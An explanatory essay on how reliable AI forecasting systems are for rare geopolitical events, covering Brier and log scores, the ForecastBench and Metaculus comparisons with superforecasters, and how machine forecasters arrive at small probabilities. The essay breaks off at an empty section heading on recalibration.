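# How reliable AI forecasts are for rare and unprecedented geopolitical events

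## Probability forecasts and the events in question

Geopolitical forecasting means estimating how likely a future political or military event is, such as an election result, a ceasefire, a coup or a war. Many forecasters now state these estimates as numerical probabilities. Much of the method goes back to competitions held between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community. IARPA paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts deal with, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the groups could use whatever methods they liked, and the most accurate group won. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make the same kind of forecast. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher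 and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such systems approached or matched human accuracy.

Forecasts are most useful to governments when they concern rare or unprecedented events, such as a war between major powers or the use of a nuclear weapon. These forecasts are also the hardest to check.

### What a forecaster claims

Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. If one of those events is a coup in some country this year, whether the coup happens doesn't establish whether 10% was the right probability. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields a single outcome, so telling a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60% takes outcomes on many questions.

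Any such tally depends on everyone agreeing afterwards whether the event happened. A question resolves when somebody settles it as yes or no under rules fixed in advance, and most of the work of writing a question goes into those rules. Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, tells writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, think through the edge cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. It also sets a test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant looking at the future could say definitively that the criteria had or had not come true. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because states now seldom declare war and prefer to speak of "special military operations". One of the IARPA questions from 2011, reprinted in *Compromising improves forecasting*,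 avoids the word "war" by asking whether a foreign military force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012.

The wording of a question can matter more than the forecast. American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in Caracas on 3 January 2026 (date from Axios: *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened*, 2026). Traders on Polymarket, a market where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid did not count because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On the same night, an account that had bet about $30,000 on Maduro losing power by the end of January was showing a gain of more than $436,000. Two people who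 expected the same events could have ended up with opposite records, depending on which contract they bought.

Some questions cannot be resolved even when they are carefully worded. Bosse and colleagues count about 8% of Metaculus questions as having had to be annulled, and estimate a rate of about 4% for questions their own software wrote. In one of their cases, a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data needed to settle the answer.

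### Calibration, discrimination and scores

Forecasters can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast calibrated if events given a probability of p happen in a share p of cases. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

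A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse. Suppose that one country in a hundred has a coup in a typical year. Someone who gives every country 1% every year has excellent calibration but no discrimination, because the forecasts don't help anyone identify the countries at higher risk. Another forecaster gives 40% to the least stable seventh of countries and 20% to the rest, when the true figures are 4% and 0.5%. That forecaster discriminates well but is badly calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau reported a similar pattern in 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

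Two scores each combine both qualities in one number. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scale runs to 2 instead of 1. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so values nearer zero are better. Some authors flip the sign. The ten forecasts below are invented.

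| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party in country A wins the election | 80% | yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Central bank of B raises its interest rate | 70% | yes | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Protests in C rise by a tenth this month | 40% | no | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Parliament of D ratifies a treaty | 90% | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Ceasefire in E lasts until the end of the month | 60% | no | 0.36 | −0.92 |
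| F expels an ambassador | 20% | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Currency of G loses 5% of its value | 30% | yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Finance minister of H leaves office | 10% | no | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Border crossing between I and J reopens | 50% | yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Coup topples the government of K | 2% | yes | 0.96 | −3.91 |
| **Average** | | | **0.241** | **−0.825** |

This forecaster shows some discrimination, with an average forecast of 54% for the six events that happened and about 33% for the four that did not. Its Brier score is still barely better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%, because of the coup. If the coup had not happened, the score would have been 0.145.

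If the forecaster had given the coup a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, the average Brier score would have risen only slightly, from 0.241 to 0.245. The average log score would have fallen from −0.825 to −1.125, and a forecast of 0% would have made it minus infinity. For this reason, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the user cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

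Infinite penalties occur in practice. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely bad log score. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought such penalties unacceptable because they make one mistaken zero an "unforgivable sin", however good the forecaster's other predictions are. His objection is reasonable for leaderboards, but a government weighing the risk of nuclear war mostly wants to know whether the chance is one in fifty or one in a thousand, and the Brier score barely distinguishes the two.

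Neither score means much on its own. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets a Brier score above zero. That forecaster averages 0.25 when every event has a true probability of 50%, and 0.09 when every event has a true probability of 10%. A low score may therefore reflect easy questions, so comparisons are fair only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

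### The forecasters

A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, the group that won the IARPA competition. After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters together in teams, which then beat every other group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this selection among the reasons for the project's win, along with training against common biases, incentives for rigorous thinking and better ways of combining forecasts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back toward the average in either of two successive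 years, over hundreds of questions, as it would be expected to if they had reached the top by chance.

A machine forecaster is a system built on one or more language models that researches a question and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The term doesn't cover statistical models that compute conflict risk from a table of country data without using a language model. The machine forecaster that Bosse and colleagues ran works in two stages. First, a language model searches the web for evidence, using what it reads to decide what to search for next. Then a model is given the question and the collected evidence and returns a probability. Because the stages are separate, researchers can give several models the same evidence and compare only their judgement.

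### Frequent, rare and unprecedented events

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past, and a reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. For example, ten coups in fifty countries over twenty years, or 1,000 country-years, give a base rate of 1% per country per year. Forecasters have to choose the class themselves, because arithmetic can't determine which one is right, and a forecaster who counts only countries with a recent coup will get a different rate.

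Events differ in how much past data they give a forecaster. Frequent events happen often enough for a forecaster to learn from a record of them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a continually renewed test for AI forecasters, generates many questions about such events from databases, for instance whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Rare events, such as a coup or the outbreak of a civil war in a given country in a given year, have precedents but a low base rate. Their probabilities are usually small, meaning below about 5%. Unprecedented events have no past case of the same kind, so a forecaster has to use a base rate from a broader class of events. The clearest example is the use of a nuclear weapon by one nuclear-armed state against another. Karger and colleagues name the offensive use of a nuclear weapon within ten years as an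 important question that lacks a well-defined series of past data.

A slight change in how an event is described can change how many precedents it has. "A state uses a nuclear weapon in war" has two, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the victim must also have nuclear weapons, there are none. "Two nuclear-armed states exchange fire" has several, including clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. The description matters for coups too. A coup attempt somewhere in the world within five years is almost certain, a coup in one named country this year is rare, and a coup there led by the navy during an election may never have happened. The capture of Maduro had no precedent if described as an American raid on a Venezuelan president. Described as American troops seizing a Latin American ruler, it had at least a partial one, since they took Manuel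 Noriega of Panama into custody in January 1990.

The three labels apply to events as described, and any event becomes unprecedented if it is described in enough detail. The distinction is therefore useful only if it is limited to details that could plausibly change the event's probability or consequences. For a nuclear attack, the day of the week can be ignored, but the victim's ability to strike back matters because it affects whether anyone would attack in the first place. This is why the two bombings of 1945 are a poor base rate for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides.

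### The forecaster who always says "no"

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the record includes some of those events. In the 1,000 country-years with ten coups, a forecaster who answers 0% every time has a squared error of 0 in 990 cases and 1 in the other ten, which gives a Brier score of 0.01. That looks much better than the 0.241 in the table of ten forecasts, even though the forecaster missed every coup.

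| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.0100 | minus infinity |
| 1% every time | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 20% in 25 country-years, five of which had coups; 0.5% in the other 975 | 0.0090 | −0.044 |

The last of these forecasters is valuable because its list of 25 warnings included half of all the coups, but this improves its Brier score by only one thousandth. Always answering "no" scores poorly when events are frequent. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved yes, so a constant "no" would have scored about 0.29, worse than answering 50% to every question.

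Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that G. K. Gilbert replied two months later that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Yet Finley was still the better forecaster. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reports that 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, while about two would have if he had issued the same number at random.

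Some statisticians would solve the problem by dropping the Brier score. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event that happens one time in ten and two forecasters, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%. The 0% forecaster gets the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.1125), which Jewson considers plainly wrong because that forecast rules out something that keeps happening. A forecaster who gave the true 10% would beat both, with 0.09. As *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains, the Brier score and the log score are both "proper", meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. The two scores can still rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently.

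Jewson proposes replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, which ranks forecasters as the log score does, and writes that it favours the 25% forecaster in every sample. This is true only if the event occurs at least once in the sample. If it never occurs, a forecaster who always gives 0% has a perfect log score as well as a perfect Brier score. A rare event can go years without occurring, and an unprecedented one has never occurred.

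Nearly everything researchers know about forecasting skill, human or machine, comes from questions that resolve soon and concern more common events. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, the IARPA questions typically resolved within twelve months, which allowed IARPA to check the answers. Bosse and colleagues at first meant to discard as trivial any question to which a simple forecaster gave less than 2% or more than 98%, and kept those questions only because there were so few. A question about a nuclear attack in the coming year might well fall in that range without being trivial. It is unclear whether skill on frequent events carries over to rare and unprecedented ones. Some of what makes a good forecaster, such as finding the right past cases and reading the news carefully, ought to help with coups and nuclear crises too, but other parts may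 depend on the steady supply of outcomes that only frequent events provide.

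## How accurate machine forecasters are on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments regularly compare machine forecasters with some of the best human forecasters on events that have not happened yet. In 2026 the best machines had roughly caught up with the humans in both. Earlier claims of parity were based on past events, and were in doubt because known outcomes could have leaked into the forecasts. Neither test has this problem, because the questions are about the future.

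### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes/no questions, half "dataset questions" and half "market questions". Software generates the dataset questions by filling templates with figures from five sources: ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, and Wikipedia. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already betting on or forecasting the answers. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use any tools. The institute waits 50 days before ranking an entry so that enough questions can resolve.

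In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best machine forecasters by 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that this lead equals about one year of AI progress. They projected that machines would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

Parity seems to have come a few months before that central date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were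 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A high p-value means that the data don't show a clear difference, which falls short of proving that the forecasters are equally accurate. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with machines being ahead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no machine had done before. Machines had already matched them on dataset questions in May. The institute gives more weight to the market result because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and working out base rates.

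The superforecasters and the current machines have answered none of the same questions, because the 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts only once, in July 2024. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the squared error of each forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. A score of zero means the forecast was as accurate as the market, and a negative score means it was more accurate. Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores in August for *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous and unreviewed analysis of ForecastBench's public data. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, compared with the market's 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220. The 95% intervals for the two adjusted scores overlap almost completely.

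### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters, the "Pros", answer some of the same questions as its machine forecasters, or "bots", in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions whose answers would be known by the end of May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

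Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the two teams. The scores are differences between the teams' log scores, multiplied by 100, so a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, and −1 means about 1% less.

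The bot team scored −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series, including a summer result even closer to zero.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
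| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The first four seasons show no steady improvement, and nearly all of the gain came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). Metaculus did not expect the gap to close this quickly. In February it projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026), but that projection was based on major models running on a standard prompt, and specialised systems do better.

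That difference matters to anyone who would simply ask a chatbot. In spring, the best bot that Metaculus ran on a standard prompt finished 18th among all the bots. In summer, the ten-bot team came within a fraction of a point of the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. Wilson reports that nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

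In the spring scores, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern is relevant to rare events because forecasters who push their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% tend to produce it, often winning by a little and sometimes losing by a lot. Metaculus doesn't say whether that explains these scores, and 99 questions are too few to tell.

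The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that humans took the first two places in spring and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot built by Jeffrey Liang won it on 5 September, the first AI to do so, and that other machines came second and fifth. Liang estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports two AI models in the top places.

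A Cup win is weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and with hundreds of them answering about fifty questions, luck strongly affects who comes first. The scoring rewards staying closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a machine that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

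### The dispute over parity

The most persistent critic of the ForecastBench result is Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project that won the IARPA competition. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections are specific enough to check. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes.

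Good Judgment mainly objects in *Not So Fast* that the machines keep improving while the superforecasters' score dates from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure. It says about eight people forecast each question, while a basic commercial order would use at least 16 and combine their views in a structured way. Teams of superforecasters beat individuals in the original IARPA research, so the 2024 score probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best.

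The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to be out yet. Differences between the old and new questions may matter little. When Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' score to match the mix of questions the machines were given, the score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Reweighting cannot correct for how the superforecasters worked, though.

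FutureEval avoids much of this objection because its Pros make new forecasts each season on the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's results in support of its own position, noting that the Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of the results then available, but it became outdated in September, when Metaculus published its spring analysis, titled *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The Pro team's forecast is still only the median of ten separate forecasts, so nobody has yet tested the machines against superforecasters who discuss questions together.

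Good Judgment also objects that the questions give machines an advantage. Interest rates, share prices and temperatures have long records and clear base rates, and developers can now study question templates that were new to the superforecasters in 2024. The institute agrees that machines may have an advantage on dataset questions, but answers that a machine now leads on market questions too. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, and cites two examples from the institute's footnotes: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

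FutureEval's results give this objection some support. In spring, the bot team beat the Pros across the 21 numeric questions, with a score of 3.47, but lost across the 63 yes/no questions (−2.51) and the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures. If the pattern is real, the bots are strongest at estimating quantities and weaker on yes/no questions, the kind a government would ask about a coup.

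The objection about time horizons has no good answer yet. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but those that have resolved are mostly the shortest ones. FutureEval's spring questions resolved within about five months, and the Cup covers four months. Human superforecasters have some record over longer periods. According to the Hindustan Times, research by Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent machines have not existed long enough to test this.

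### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can score fairly well by repeating that price, and GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. The ForecastBench team, quoted by Good Judgment, found a correlation of 0.994 between the model's forecasts and the prices it had seen, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

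Seeing the market price helps a weak forecaster a great deal. ForecastBench publishes scores on an index from 0 to 100, on which someone who always answers 50% gets 50. Dominus calculates that the benchmark's baseline models, which have no search tools, score 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price as their forecast. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given.

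Cassi's system openly uses the market price. It first makes its own forecast, and if that differs significantly from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain compared with the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 at the time. Using the price is legitimate, since the superforecasters also had it and some mentioned it in their written reasoning.

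Copying can't fully account for Cassi's result, because a copier would at best score zero on the adjusted scale and Cassi did better than that. It is less certain that Cassi beats the market. When each is tested alone, Cassi's lead over the market is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004), and so is the superforecasters' (p = 0.017). But a few of the 527 entries will look good by chance, and once Dominus corrects for that, no entry demonstrably beats the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable up to a point, but people singled out Cassi because it was top of the leaderboard.

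Other evidence is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, an unreviewed preprint that Vaticinus Research released in June 2026, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that frontier models add almost no information to a liquid market's price and that larger models do no better, whereas superforecasters clearly add some. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. The system relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its own explanations. By contrast, the Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader can't profit by agreeing with the market price, so this system must have found mistakes in some markets, though perhaps in small and neglected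 ones.

An AI forecaster's dependence on market prices matters most to a government when no market covers its question. Markets on elections and interest rates attract enough money to produce informative prices. But there may be no market on whether a particular general will turn on a particular president, and a system that depends on prices would then lose part of its accuracy. FutureEval is a better guide to how AI performs on such questions because the Pros' forecasts were hidden from the bots, although bots that search the web could still find prices for similar questions elsewhere.

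### Geopolitics and small probabilities in the tests

Neither organisation's headline results show how well machines forecast geopolitics in particular. Metaculus lists 17 categories for its spring questions, including "Geopolitics" and "Nuclear Technology & Risks", but doesn't say how many questions fell into each. The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement has no breakdown by topic. Of the five sources for the institute's dataset questions, only ACLED covers political violence, and the ACLED questions tend to be about the number of events in places where they are already common.

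More is known about small probabilities. Dominus finds that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters faced many very unlikely outcomes. But that figure combines events that were almost certain to happen with events that were almost certain not to. Many of these questions were also all but settled, judging by the market. A forecaster who gives a party far behind in the polls a 2% chance of winning next week's election can see why a win is unlikely, but a 2% estimate for a coup this year depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

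None of these results includes a count of the rare events that occurred. In the comparisons with humans, that count must be small. The spring FutureEval comparison had 63 yes/no questions. Even if each had concerned an event with a 2% chance, we would expect only one or two of the events to occur, and there would be a 28% chance that none did. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions is based on 57 questions, fewer than half of which were near 0% or 100%. The machines have answered far more, up to about 3,000 market questions each, so researchers could use ForecastBench's public data to check whether events that machines put at 2% happen about 2% of the time. That would be a useful test of calibration, but mostly on sports, elections and prices.

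Here too, errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. If a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true probability is 4%, the mistake adds only 0.0009 per question to the score on average, while the 95% interval around Cassi's market score is about 0.035 wide. A machine could understate the probability of every unlikely event by a factor of four and still appear level with the superforecasters. FutureEval's logarithmic scores would reveal the mistake only if some of those events happened.

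Matching the Pros on ordinary questions is some evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. To match them over a season, a machine must find relevant news, read resolution rules correctly and choose sensible base rates most of the time, and forecasting coups requires the same skills. That is a good reason to take a specialised machine's estimate about as seriously as a single superforecaster's. How seriously to take the superforecaster's estimate of a rare event is a separate matter, because the IARPA questions were also mostly about more common events.

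On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two commercial systems for the probability that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The second estimate is more than twice the first, and tournament results don't show whether either is reliable or which is better. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his own views.

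Leaders also tend to ask what would happen if they took a particular action, such as whether a blockade would make a war more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

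Forecasts about AI itself are a closer test of how well forecasters handle unprecedented events. According to the same article, the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous prize problems in mathematics, that year. The article lists this forecast as one of the failures. One such miss proves little, and some experts think the yearly underestimates are a single error repeated, since AI abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI progress, though it works well on most questions. Humans and machines both rely on that method, so they can miss the same event when it fails.

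## How a machine forecaster arrives at a small probability

Suppose a government asks a machine forecaster whether state A will strike state B within 30 days, and the system answers 1%. The system reaches that number by searching the news, making a first estimate, running a language model several times and combining the runs according to a rule. Often a formula then adjusts the result. Developers keep a step if it improves their average score over hundreds of questions, but such a step can still move a small probability by a factor of ten in the wrong direction.

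### Research

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks the question into sub-questions, turns them into search queries and filters the results for relevance and recency. For a strike, the sub-questions might be whether A has moved aircraft closer to B, whether the two governments are still talking, and whether A has struck B before. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which each run of the model bases its next search on what its earlier searches found.

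Search makes forecasts much more accurate. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that soon closed, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A model whose training data ends months before the question has no information about a recent mobilisation unless it searches.

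A single research step can also change a small probability a lot. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports the running estimates from one of five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The estimate was 5% after the first search, when the model cited a success rate below 1% for renaming attempts. It rose to 65% after the model retrieved reports that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Seven inconclusive steps later, the final estimate was 28%, because the model inferred that WorldAtlas used static map images, which take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. The other four runs did not account for the static images, and the average of all five was 57%.

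One report of troop movements could swing a run on the strike question in the same way. Search results are probably skewed toward alarming reports too, since journalists write more about feared strikes than about uneventful weeks.

### The first estimate

Metaculus runs dozens of bots on a single published prompt. The model receives the question, the resolution rules, a summary of the news and the date. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Metaculus also tells it to remember that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly.

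Leaning toward "no" is good advice for a tournament, where most questions resolve "no". Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that 18.8% of comparable questions in an earlier Metaculus tournament had resolved "yes". Answering 18.8% to every question in the next tournament would have scored 22.3, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That is nearly half the score of the best single model in the comparison, which was 45.8.

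In the strike example, the instruction to give the status quo extra weight may count the same fact twice. If A has struck B in 2% of comparable months, that base rate already reflects how rarely the status quo changes, and a model that then follows the instruction might lower its estimate to 1%. If A is already bombing B every week, the status quo is another strike, so the extra weight would raise the estimate instead. How far the instruction moves a 2% estimate in practice doesn't seem to be known. The answer format may also matter. The prompt asks for a percentage between 0 and 100 with a two-letter placeholder, and a model that takes this to mean a whole number can't give an estimate between 0% and 1%.

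Alur and colleagues find that language models also have the opposite tendency, which is to hedge by giving answers too close to 50%. They suspect that the cause is training on human ratings of the models' answers. In one example, a model was asked in July 2024 whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. It calculated that such a record falls in about 0.13% of weeks, which works out at roughly 0.6% for the month. It nonetheless gave the record a 3% chance of falling, partly to cover "low-but-non-zero unknowns". The record survived. Alur and colleagues treat the increase as hedging, but some of it was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month. A single case is not enough to determine how much.

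### Scenarios

In Mantic's system, the model lists scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight, and specifies a curve for when the event would happen under each one. The software adds the weighted curves and uses the result to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. Because the same combined curve covers every deadline, the 30-day forecast can't contradict the one-year forecast.

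Suppose the model gives a 10% weight to an attack on A by a militia that B backs, after which A would have a 20% chance of striking within the month. It gives a 20% weight to the collapse of talks, with a 5% chance of a strike, and a 70% weight to continued calm, with a 0.1% chance. These scenarios contribute 2%, 1% and 0.07%, for a total of about 3.1%. If the model omits the militia attack and counts those cases as calm, the total falls to about 1.1%. Losing two percentage points would hardly matter to a 60% forecast, but here it removes about two-thirds of the probability.

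### Combining several runs

A language model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, so most developers run it repeatedly and combine the results. The AIA Forecaster uses ten runs, and Metaculus (2026) combines five for each of its own bots. Suppose five runs on the strike question give 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%. The median is 1% and the mean is 3.9%.

Alur and colleagues give a mathematical reason for averaging. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual forecasts' squared errors. In this example, the mean beats a randomly chosen run by 0.0031 Brier points on average, whether or not A strikes. But the argument only compares the mean with a single run, so it doesn't help anyone choose between 3.9% and 1%. Test scores don't help much either, because the mean and median scored almost the same on 498 past ForecastBench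 questions (0.1140 and 0.1138, compared with 0.1182 for a single run).

The choice between the mean and the median should depend on why one run gave 15%. The mean is better if that run found a credible report that the other four missed, though even the mean may then be too low, and the median is better if the run misread the question or mistook an old article for a new one. For ordinary questions, developers can use whichever rule works slightly better on average, but for a rare event the median may discard the only warning.

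The AIA Forecaster tries to find out which it is. Another run of the model, which Alur and colleagues call a supervisor, reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts, identifies where they disagree and searches for evidence to resolve the disagreements. Its revised forecast replaces the mean only if it reports high confidence in the change. This produced a Brier score of 0.1125. When the supervisor had to combine the forecasts without new searches, the score was 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. For the strike, the supervisor would look for the report behind the 15% forecast. If it couldn't confirm or refute that report, the final forecast would remain 3.9%.

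Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Thinking Machines reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make such similar predictions that combining them adds little. The best five-run combination it found had two runs of Mantic's trained model and one each of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. If four models all give 1% after reading the same articles and choosing the same reference class, their forecasts are closer to a single estimate than to four independent ones.

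### Recalibration

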